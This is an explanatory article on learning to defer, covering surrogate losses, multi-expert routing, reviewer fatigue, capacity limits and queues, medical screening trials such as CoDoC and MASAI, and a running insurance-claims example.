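A claim for a stolen laptop lists a serial number that also appears in an older claim. The model scores it 0.97, and refusing it loses 45 on average. An adjuster can phone the shop and ask whether somebody misprinted the receipt, and adjusters who do so are right 99 percent of the time. A review then costs 30 plus 1 percent of 530, or about 35, so the adjuster should decide even though the model is nearly certain. If the insurer assumed that adjusters err on 5 percent of all claims, whatever the type, a review would appear to cost 56.50, and the insurer would refuse the claim automatically.

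The model's inputs don't include the shop's answer. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by letting the person use information that the model lacks. The rule needs only the person's average success rate on claims with the same model inputs.

### Training a model to defer

Learning to defer trains two functions. The classifier h gives an answer, and the rejector r equals 1 when the person should decide and 0 otherwise. The system loss counts the mistakes of whoever decides:

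$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf 1\{h(X)\ne Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(X)=0\}+\mathbf 1\{M\ne Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(X)=1\}\bigr].$$

In the insurer's sample week, the model made 235 errors on 7,500 claims. If adjusters got 5 percent of the other 2,500 wrong, they made another 125 errors, and the system loss was 360 / 10,000, or 3.6 percent. Unlike selective risk, this figure covers every claim.

Ordinary training can't minimise the system loss directly. It lowers a loss by making small changes to a model's parameters, but a small change usually leaves a count of errors the same, so the count gives no direction for the next change. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions. Madras and colleagues used a smooth loss in their original work on learning to defer, but Mozannar and Sontag showed that minimising it can produce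 the wrong rule.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as an extra class. With K possible answers, the model computes K + 1 scores and converts them into probabilities q that sum to 1. For a training case with true answer y and human answer m, the loss is

$$-\log q_y\;-\;\mathbf 1\{m=y\}\,\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the true answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only if the person got the case right.

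To see why this works, average the loss over many cases with the same x. Each answer k then has weight Pr(Y = k | x), and "defer" has weight α(x), the chance that the person is right. The answers' weights sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + α(x). The loss is lowest when the probabilities are in proportion to the weights:

$$q_k=\frac{\Pr(Y=k\mid x)}{1+\alpha(x)},\qquad q_{\text{defer}}=\frac{\alpha(x)}{1+\alpha(x)}.$$

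Dividing the weights by their sum doesn't change their order, so the option with the largest q is the optimal decision. For the ceiling claim, the weights for pay, refuse and defer are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, which give probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the model pays. For the laptop, the weights are 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99, which give probabilities of 0.015, 0.487 and 0.497, so the model narrowly defers.

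This version ignores the review fee and treats both kinds of mistake alike. Mozannar and Sontag's general version accounts for costs by weighting each option by the highest cost of any option on that case minus its own cost. For a good claim that the adjuster gets right, refusing costs 1,500, review costs 30 and paying the claim costs 0, so the weights are 0, 1,470 and 1,500.

### Probabilities above 1

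A manager might want the trained model's estimate of how often the adjuster is right. Solving the formula for q_defer gives

$$\alpha=\frac{q_{\text{defer}}}{1-q_{\text{defer}}}.$$

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, noticed that this estimate exceeds 1 whenever q_defer is above one half. At 0.6, it would give the adjuster a 150 percent chance of being right. A perfectly trained model never produces a q_defer above one half, but the method doesn't prevent a real one from doing so.

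They tested this on small photographs in ten categories with a simulated expert who was right 75 percent of the time on five categories and 20 percent of the time on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4 percent of the test images. After they rounded those estimates down to 1, the calibration error was still 7.58 percent.

Their one-vs-all method replaces the shared probabilities with separate yes/no questions. The model separately estimates the probability that each answer is correct and the probability that the expert will be right. The estimate for the expert always lies between 0 and 1, and minimising the new loss still leads to the optimal rule. In the same test, the calibration error fell to 3.01 percent. Accuracy did not fall in their experiments, but the estimates for the possible answers no longer have to sum to 1.

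The original fault can leave decisions unchanged, because the right option may still have the largest score. It matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to recalculate which claims to defer after the review fee changes.

### Joint training or a rule added afterwards

A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and defer when the person is predicted to be more likely than the classifier to be right. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this gives the optimal rule if both models can represent any pattern, but they object to the method when the models can't.

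In their example, the classifier can draw only a straight boundary between two answers, and the cases come from two groups. The person makes no mistakes on the larger group, where no straight boundary works. A classifier trained alone on both groups is likely to fit neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, the larger group can go to the person and the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one, where a straight boundary separates the answers well.

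However, finding such a pair is hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied problems with two possible answers where the classifier and the rejector each have a straight boundary and some pair makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, the rate from coin tossing. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds an error-free straight boundary if one exists.

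The difficulty appears when the person answers "no" to everything. The system then says "yes" only where the classifier says "yes" and the rejector does not defer to the person. Finding the right classifier and rejector therefore means finding two boundaries that together enclose all the "yes" cases, which was already known to be hard.

This is a worst-case result, and moderately sized problems can still be solved exactly. Mozannar and colleagues did so with integer programming. For larger ones they proposed another surrogate:

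$$-2\log\bigl(q_y+\mathbf 1\{m=y\}\,q_{\text{defer}}\bigr).$$

If the person is right, the model can put its probability on either the true answer or "defer" without penalty. The 2020 loss, by contrast, keeps training the classifier to fit these cases even after the model has learned to defer on them.

On artificial data where an error-free pair exists, both new methods came close to zero error and none of the older ones did. On noisier artificial data, the best possible error rate was about 7.5 percent. Integer programming reached 11.2 percent, the new surrogate 17.8 and the best older method 21.4. On real datasets, the new surrogate was only competitive with the best older methods, so the strongest evidence for it comes from artificial data designed to suit it.

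They also couldn't prove that the new loss, like the 2020 loss, leads to the optimal rule when the models are unrestricted. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) introduced losses with both guarantees.

Even with a better loss, joint training may produce a classifier that is very bad at the claims it relies on adjusters to handle. If the adjusters who know water damage leave, the insurer has neither a person nor a model to assess those claims. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that trains the classifier on every case, but their guarantee then no longer holds.

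A deferral rule added after training doesn't change the classifier, so the insurer can refit the rule whenever its staff change. It also works with a model that the insurer bought and can't retrain. Joint training makes more sense when the model is too small to learn everything and the strengths of the people it works with are known and unlikely to change.

### CoDoC

Google's CoDoC adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model for medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a preprint that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They kept the diagnostic model fixed because regulation, engineering or intellectual property often prevents a hospital from changing it. CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score for an image to either accept the model's prediction or send the image through the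 usual clinical process.

To fit the rule, a hospital needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test for each past case. CoDoC sorts the cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and what the clinicians concluded, and estimates how the scores are distributed in each group. From these distributions it calculates, for every score, whether the clinicians or the model would do better at a chosen balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

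CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions so that they cross at definite scores. Testing pairs of thresholds on past cases would be simpler, but diseases are rare. The British breast-screening data used to fit the rule had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can do equally well on past cases but perform differently on new ones.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had cancer. The usual process there has two readers, with a third if needed. CoDoC's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 68.3 percent, against 67.6 for the usual process, and its specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 96.9 percent, against 96.1. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. The abstract reports 25 percent fewer false positives, but these specificities correspond to a cut of about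 20 percent.

A second test shows that a model can be useful even when it is less accurate than the clinicians. In an American dataset, the model alone had a sensitivity of 86.7 percent and a specificity of 70.0 percent, while the clinicians had 96.7 and 84.5 percent. CoDoC kept the clinicians' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9 percent. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by more than three points.

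Deferral helps only if the model and the clinicians fail on different cases and the score helps tell those cases apart. CoDoC reduced false positives for tuberculosis by 5 to 15 percent with three of five commercial X-ray systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two.

All of these tests combined past clinical decisions with model scores on a computer, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical. A large British study published in March 2026 tested Google's AI as the second reader of each mammogram. It found more invasive cancers and fewer false positives, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often. The study didn't test whether a system can choose which scans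 people should read.

### Choosing among several experts

With several adjusters, the insurer should compare the model's expected loss with each adjuster's expected loss plus fee, and choose the lowest. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious way to train such a system, adding one extra class per adjuster, works badly when experts overlap.

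Suppose ten adjusters are each right on 90 percent of claims. The weights now sum to 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, so a 0.97 probability of "refuse" shrinks to 0.097. The options stay in the same order, but training gets worse because every adjuster who gets a claim right adds a term to the loss. A claim that all ten get right therefore has eleven times the weight of one that they all get wrong, and most of the training weight goes to claims that almost anyone could decide.

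An earlier fix rewards only one correct expert per case, the one the model already scores highest. This caps the weight, but it lowers the scores of all the other experts who were also right. If the model initially scores a generalist slightly above the adjuster who knows battery fires, the gap can widen until that adjuster gets no scooter claims.

Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate yes/no estimator, much like the one-vs-all repair, and keep a single set of class probabilities that sum to 1. Their loss did better than the extra-class loss in all 36 matched comparisons on pictures of clothing. Another weakness of the older losses for several experts is that minimising them can fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule even when one exists, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out. They inherited this weakness from the single-expert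 versions.

### Fewer answers from each expert

Standard training requires every expert's answer on every training case. With five adjusters and 1,000 claims, that means 5,000 assessments. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert per case. It keeps a set of deferral rules that are consistent with the answers so far. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask for an answer when the remaining rules disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries.

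Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) used as few as 20 labelled examples per expert in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. They trained a model on these examples to predict whether each expert would be right on the remaining training cases, then trained the deferral system on those predictions. The model can also adapt to an expert who joins later, using a few of that person's past decisions.

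The experts were artificial, which makes the result less impressive. On the photographs, each was always right in eight of the ten categories and always wrong in the other two, so two examples per category are enough to show where such an expert errs. It would take far more examples to measure the accuracy of an adjuster who is right on 80 percent of water-damage claims and 90 percent of thefts.

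### Sending advice along with the case

The ceiling claim was a poor one to defer because the adjuster had no better evidence than the model. Suppose a surveyor's report costs 60 and reduces the adjuster's error rate on such claims from 50 to 5 percent. The expected loss is then 142.50, made up of 30 for the adjuster, 60 for the report and 52.50 for the remaining mistakes. That is less than the expected loss of 225 from paying automatically, so the insurer should order the report and defer.

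*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that picks both an expert and a source of information before seeing what the source contains. The system has to consider them together because the same report may correct one expert's mistakes but add nothing to another's judgement.

Multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice can train a system to make the wrong choice. In one example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with one common loss, training scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, where lower is better. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so training prefers the second.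 The first expert scores worse only because of the high penalty with advice, which the best policy would not request.

Training also becomes expensive if the insurer has to buy every report for every past claim. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by using as a reference one expert who gets no advice, whose result is available on every record. Suppose an adjuster with a report errs on 10 percent of the claims the reference expert gets right and 60 percent of those the reference expert gets wrong. If the reference expert is wrong on 20 percent of claims, the adjuster's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Records without the report still help to estimate the reference expert's error rate.

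### Experts who get tired

All of these methods assume that a person performs equally well throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning.

They propose a rule that depends on time. The person decides case x at time t when

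$$\Pr\nolimits_t(M_t=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y\Pr(Y=y\mid x).$$

The right side has no t because fatigue doesn't affect the model. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, estimates the left side. Its inputs are the current case and whether the person was right on the last deferred case that somebody checked.

They tested it on the ten-category photographs with three simulated experts, whose accuracy changed over a session as that of three real annotators had. Compared with a rule that ignored time, it raised accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent, from 91.5 to 93.7 and from 93.9 to 94.8. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar: 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

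Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback on the person's recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped in a way not seen in the training data. An insurer whose adjusters tire predictably could therefore get most of the gain by tracking how long they have been working, without recording each person's mistakes. That would also reduce the risk, raised by the researchers, that an employer might use such records to monitor its staff.

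When a system that relies on feedback stops deferring to a tired adjuster, it no longer receives that adjuster's answers, so it can't detect whether their accuracy recovers after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring an occasional case to check.

### Where the human answers come from

The main objection to learning to defer is that it needs data few organisations have. Each training case must include the model's input, the person's decision and the correct answer. An insurer's files usually have the first two, and often the adjuster's decision also serves as the correct answer. A system trained on such files would defer far too much, because adjusters are never wrong in its training data.

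Researchers have often avoided the problem by simulating experts. Verma and Nalisnick used a second neural network, with an accuracy of 74 percent, in place of a dermatologist. Mou and colleagues simulated a tiring radiologist using published fatigue curves, which they exaggerated to make differences between the methods visible. They say that their system needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

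Simulated experts make deferral look easier than it is because their mistakes usually follow simple patterns, such as failing on certain categories, that a rejector can learn quickly. A real adjuster's mistakes may depend on details missing from the model's input.

Mozannar and colleagues assembled five datasets with real human answers, each containing about 1,000 to 25,000 cases. They cover everyday photographs, hate speech, criminal risk and chest X-rays. In the hate speech and X-ray sets, however, the correct answer is defined as the consensus of several annotators, and the human answer comes from one of those annotators chosen at random. This inflates the person's measured accuracy, because their own answer counts towards the consensus. If three people answer a yes/no question by tossing coins and the majority answer is treated as correct, each of them is right 75 percent of the time.

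CoDoC is the best answer to the objection, since it used real clinicians' decisions and biopsy-confirmed cancers. But those clinicians were reading every scan, and they may perform differently when they receive only the cases a machine sends them. The newer methods that need fewer expert decisions don't make it easier to establish the true answers. DeSalvo and colleagues assume that the true answers are already known, and Ramgolam and colleagues had them for every training case.

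The number of claims the insurer must investigate fully to check its adjusters depends on the decision. For the ceiling claims, 50 would be plenty, because adjusters who are right half the time would get about 25 wrong, far more than the roughly 9 at which a review breaks even. For the laptop claims, a review is worthwhile only if adjusters err on fewer than 2.8 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the insurer needs 105 correct decisions in a row, and adjusters with a true error rate of 1 percent have only about a one in three chance of achieving that.

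## Deciding when there are too few reviewers

The insurer's cost-based thresholds assume that adjusters have time to review every claim sent to them. Suppose that each week 8,000 of 10,000 claims score below 0.06, 400 score above 0.98, and 1,600 score in between. With perfect reviewers who cost 30 per claim, the rule sends those 1,600 to review. If the adjusters can review only 800 claims a week, the thresholds don't determine which 800. Usually adjusters review claims in the order they arrive and the rest wait, so the backlog grows by 800 claims a week.

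The fixed thresholds fail because they are based only on a review's benefit and its fee. When review slots are scarce, reviewing one claim also means not reviewing another.

### Ranking claims by what a review would save

Before the fee, a perfect review saves the expected loss from the cheaper automatic action:

$$s(p)=\min\{500p,\;1500(1-p)\}.$$

The insurer should rank claims by s and fill the slots from the top. If it reviewed one claim and left out another with a higher s, swapping the two would save more money for the same fee. In the table, the average savings assume that scores spread evenly within each group:

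| Score | Claims | Average saving from a review, before the fee | Action with 1,600 slots | Action with 800 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 8,000 | under 30 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.06 to 0.20 | 700 | 65 | Review | Pay |
| 0.20 to 0.933 | 800 | 237.50 | Review | Review |
| 0.933 to 0.98 | 100 | 65 | Review | Refuse |
| Above 0.98 | 400 | under 30 | Refuse | Refuse |

Ranking the claims saves 190,000 a week before fees. Reviewing them in order of arrival would pick 800 of the 1,600 more or less at random and save about 121,000, even if the insurer took the cheaper automatic action on the rest. The fees are 24,000 either way, so ignoring the ranking loses about 69,000 a week, almost three times the fees.

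The insurer has to rank claims using its own costs. If it reviewed the claims with scores nearest 0.5, as Muric and Minton recommend for equal costs, it would choose some claims scoring 0.18 instead of others scoring 0.9, and save about 10,500 less.

### The shadow price of a review

The same result follows from adding a charge to the price of a review. Let the insurer pay an imaginary λ for each slot on top of the real fee, and review a claim only when

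$$s(p)>30+\lambda.$$

It then raises λ until no more than 800 claims qualify. Here λ reaches 70, which makes the effective price of a review 100. The lower threshold becomes 100/500 = 0.20 and the upper one 1 − 100/1,500 = 0.933. The bicycle claim, at 0.30, still gets a review because the review saves 150, which is more than its effective price.

The charge λ is the shadow price, the value of one more slot. An 801st review would go to a claim scoring just outside the band and would save 100 for a fee of 30, a net gain of 70. The insurer should therefore pay for overtime as long as an extra review costs less than 100 in total. The shadow price falls as slots are added, to 35 with 1,200 slots and to zero with 1,600.

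If reviewers make mistakes, s must also subtract the expected cost of those mistakes. With a 5 percent error rate, the original cost rule sends only about 907 of these claims to review. Reducing that number to 800 requires a shadow price of about 20 instead of 70, because a fallible review is worth less. An insurer that assumes its adjusters make no mistakes will therefore overestimate what it gains by hiring more of them.

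Reviews also differ in length. Suppose reviewing a fire claim takes three hours and saves 900 after the fee, while reviewing a theft claim takes 15 minutes and saves 150. The theft review saves 600 per hour and the fire review 300, so when hours are scarce, reviewers should take the theft claim first. Scheduling by savings per hour can leave a gap too short for the next claim, but the loss is small when each review takes a small part of the week.

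A ranking based on the score is unreliable for the same claims as the score itself. The electric scooter fire scored 0.03, so reviewing it appears to save 15, and the claim falls far below the cutoff. If the insurer wants people to see unfamiliar claims, it has to reserve slots for them outside the ranking.

### Several reviewers, each with a limit

Reviewers differ in skill, and the best one can't take every case. Suppose two claims arrive, and a specialist and a generalist can each review one. The specialist is right on 95 percent of claims like either of them. The generalist is right on 90 percent of claims like the first and 50 percent of claims like the second. If the first claim goes to the specialist, as the better reviewer, the generalist gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.45. Giving the first claim to the generalist and the second to the specialist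 raises that to 1.85.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) avoid this mistake by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. An optimisation program then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions, within every analyst's limit for that batch. The researchers give expensive mistakes more weight in training. The limits are used only in the assignment step, so a manager can change them without retraining the models, for example when an analyst is on leave.

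They tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided the alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The main comparison method handled alerts one at a time and moved to the next-best analyst when the best one was full. The table gives the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful rejection as 0.057. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the alert model flagged:

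| Method | 5 percent flagged | 15 percent flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| One alert at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Whole batch at once | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4 percent over six settings, which roughly fits their figures for the one-at-a-time method. Batch assignment may not account for all of the saving, because the two methods also predicted the analysts' accuracy differently, one with a single model for the whole team and the other with a separate model for each analyst. In one of the six settings, the batch method did no better than random assignment. The models there ranked the analysts' right and wrong decisions worse than chance would, and an optimiser can't assign cases well using such estimates.

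Optimal assignment can also be unfair to a skilled analyst, who may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly selected cases and judging performance on those.

Batching requires cases that can wait for one another. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study cases that arrive one by one, when each decider, human or machine, must handle a fixed share of them in the long run. They prove that the best rule gives case x to the decider a with the highest

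$$\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a,$$

where μ_a(x) is that decider's chance of being right and λ_a is that decider's own shadow price. In the example with two claims, any price for the specialist between 0.05 and 0.45, with the generalist free, produces the better assignment.

With two deciders, the rule ranks cases by the difference in accuracy. Suppose an adjuster is right on 99 percent of theft claims and 80 percent of water-damage claims, and the model is right on 97 and 55 percent. The adjuster is better at both, but limited review time is more useful on water damage, where the adjuster adds 25 points of accuracy. An insurer that gave adjusters the claims they judge most accurately would send them thefts, where they add only 2 points.

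Neither the deciders' accuracies nor the penalties for using them are known at the start, so Wu and colleagues learn both as cases arrive. Each decider has a counter that rises by 1 when that decider gets a case and falls by its allotted share with every case that arrives. A decider's score is its estimated accuracy minus a penalty equal to half the counter. If an adjuster should get 10 percent of cases, one assignment raises the counter from 0 to 0.9 and so lowers the adjuster's score by 0.45. The penalty then shrinks by 0.05 with every case that goes to another decider.

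In one test, the system divided 2,000 tissue images from one hospital between two classifiers, which had been trained on images from two other hospitals. When each classifier had to take half the images, the system was wrong on about 23 percent. A benchmark that learned the classifiers' strengths from the test data, and could assign any number of images to either, was wrong on 16 percent. The system also beat random assignment at the same shares in experiments with language models, with bank marketing data, and with a person and a neural network labelling noisy photographs. Assigning 100 cases at a time modestly improved the results on the bank data further.

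In these experiments the system learned the right answer immediately after every decision, but an insurer rarely learns whether it was right to pay a claim automatically. The limits also apply only to shares of cases over the long run, so an adjuster could receive 10 percent of claims overall, as intended, and still find 40 waiting on a Monday morning.

### When cases have to wait

The 800 weekly slots correspond to a team that clears 20 claims an hour for 40 hours. If all the week's claims were available on Monday, the team could work through the best 800 without a gap. But when claims arrive at random times, the team is sometimes idle and sometimes behind, and it can't recover the idle time.

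The simplest queue model shows how quickly delays grow. If a claims arrive per hour and the team can clear c, the average time from arrival to decision is

$$W=\frac{1}{c-a}\text{ hours}.$$

With c = 20, a claim takes 15 minutes on average at 16 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 19. Both times include the three-minute review. At 20 arrivals an hour, the average grows without limit, even though the team can in principle handle that many.

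The model assumes that claims arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the whole team works on one claim at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a claim. The formula gives the long-run average, not the average for the first hour of a shift. In practice, several of these assumptions fail. For example, a storm produces hundreds of related claims at once. Ten adjusters working separately, each taking 30 minutes per claim, also clear 20 claims an hour, but they can't decide any of them in 15 minutes.

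A rule with fixed thresholds does not account for the delay that each claim imposes on the others. In this model, a slight increase in the arrival rate adds c/(c − a)² hours of total waiting per extra claim. At 16 arrivals, that is 1.25 hours, of which only 15 minutes is the extra claim's own time. At 19 arrivals, it is 20 hours, of which only one hour is the extra claim's own. If an hour's delay to a claim costs 2, the congestion charge on a review is 2.50 at 16 arrivals and 40 at 19. The lower threshold should then be 32.50/500, or about 0.07, when the team is moderately busy, and 70/500, or 0.14, when it is nearly full.

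The team reviews 640 claims a week at 16 arrivals an hour and 760 at 19. If scores are spread evenly as before, an insurer that keeps waits short by reviewing 120 fewer claims forgoes about 12,500 a week in savings after fees. That is probably too much to give up to save a bicycle owner 45 minutes. But if a specialist panel clears 20 cases a week, the same formula gives a wait of a quarter of a week at 16 arrivals a week and a whole week at 19, and the longer wait could be a serious hardship for a family with no roof.

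Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for deciding when a language model should send questions to experts who have a queue. The model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system either gives the most common answer or sends the question to the experts, who are always right. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a deferral, plus 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts had a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in each round, and the queue held at most eight questions.

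The best rule defers a question when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the full expected loss from adding to the queue, including later delays. If questions never had to queue, the rule would defer any answer with less than a 75 percent chance of being right. With these service times, the cutoff is at most about 69 percent, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the rule accepts the model's answer regardless of its chance of being right.

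The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, but it gets correct answers only for the questions it defers to the experts. If its early data miss a few of the model's failures, it may start accepting the model's answers at a level where they are unreliable, and then never collect the evidence to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious, low estimate of accuracy, which sends more questions to the experts while there is little data.

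They replayed questions from two mathematics datasets and one set of medical exam questions. Rules that considered the queue generally did much better than rules that ignored it, except when the experts answered everything before the next question arrived. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers predicted accuracy poorly. The smaller of the two main models was right only 68 percent of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. A rule that considered the queue but treated agreement as a true probability had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best method, though the same rule was competitive on the mathematics questions. A queue-aware rule therefore still needs calibrated scores. The experts in the study never made mistakes, so the results provide little evidence about experts who do.

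### Work that tires the reviewer

Sending a case to a person can also make that person less accurate on later cases. Mou and colleagues' system responds to a reviewer's changing accuracy but doesn't account for how deferring a case will affect later ones. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) build that effect into the deferral decision. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, more than triple the usual 50.

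The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises over the first few cases, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example it starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and falls towards 70. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to fatigue. The method, FALCON, receives the current image and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise correct decisions over a session of 100 or 200 images while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. Penalties for breaking those limits rise and fall during training, so they act as estimates of how much loosening each limit would improve the results.

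The simulated person is equally accurate on every image at a given level of fatigue. FALCON therefore has to learn which images the model is likely to get wrong, and whether to send the current image to the person or keep the person fresh for later ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over every possible split of work between the person and the model. On photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best older method scored 71.0. FALCON's lead was 0.9 points on colon tissue slides, 1.1 on photographs labelled by emotion, and 1.5 on microscope images of mouse bone. The lead also depended on how fast the person tired. When the researchers trained each method for a particular fatigue curve, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a person who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. In the rapid case, the person's accuracy fell from above 90 percent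 to below 50 within 80 images, so deferring to the exhausted person was worse than relying on the model, which was right on about 65 percent.

The researchers also used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again did best, but the researchers applied the mammogram readers' decline to a simulated person looking at colon slides. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session. An insurer could use the idea without implementing FALCON by measuring how much its adjusters decline over a shift, then raising the threshold for sending them cases late in the shift.

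### A trial in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that scores can be used to ration scarce experts' time comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about half of them, commercial software scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

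At least one person read every image, so the rule only decided which images got a second reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of sending second readings to high-risk images from the benefit of showing radiologists the software's findings.

The interim analysis, one of three the researchers published, covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group had slightly more recalls for further tests (2.2 percent against 2.0), and both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent.

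*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the next analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, it fell from 200 to about 112 per 100 women, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reading. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

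Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't enough to show that the rule is safe. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore reported interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. If the rule saved work by missing cancers, there should be more interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.

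That 12 percent reduction was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether the AI group did worse by more than a set margin, and the group did not. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5 percent against 73.8, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates. So the Swedish programme could cut almost half the readings without a detectable loss of safety. The trial kept a radiologist on every image, so it doesn't show that the programme could also drop the remaining reader for images with low scores.

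### Where the overflow goes

Even a well-priced rule will sometimes send people more than they can handle, so it needs a stated action for the overflow. In the insurer's week, 800 of the 1,600 claims in the original review band get no slot: 700 with an average score of 0.13 and 100 with an average of about 0.957. The insurer can pay them, refuse them, take the cheaper action on each, or let them wait. With scores spread evenly, the expected results are:

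| Action on the 800 claims | Bad claims paid | Valid claims refused | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper action on each | 91 | 4 | 52,000 |
| Pay all | 187 | 0 | 93,000 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 613 | 920,000 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | Backlog grows by 800 a week |

Refusing every case is by far the most harmful choice, and most of the people it hurts have valid claims. In the fraud experiments, Alves and colleagues counted a wrongful rejection as only about an eighteenth as bad as a missed fraud in their main setting. Rejecting every alert still produced a higher total weighted loss than any other method.

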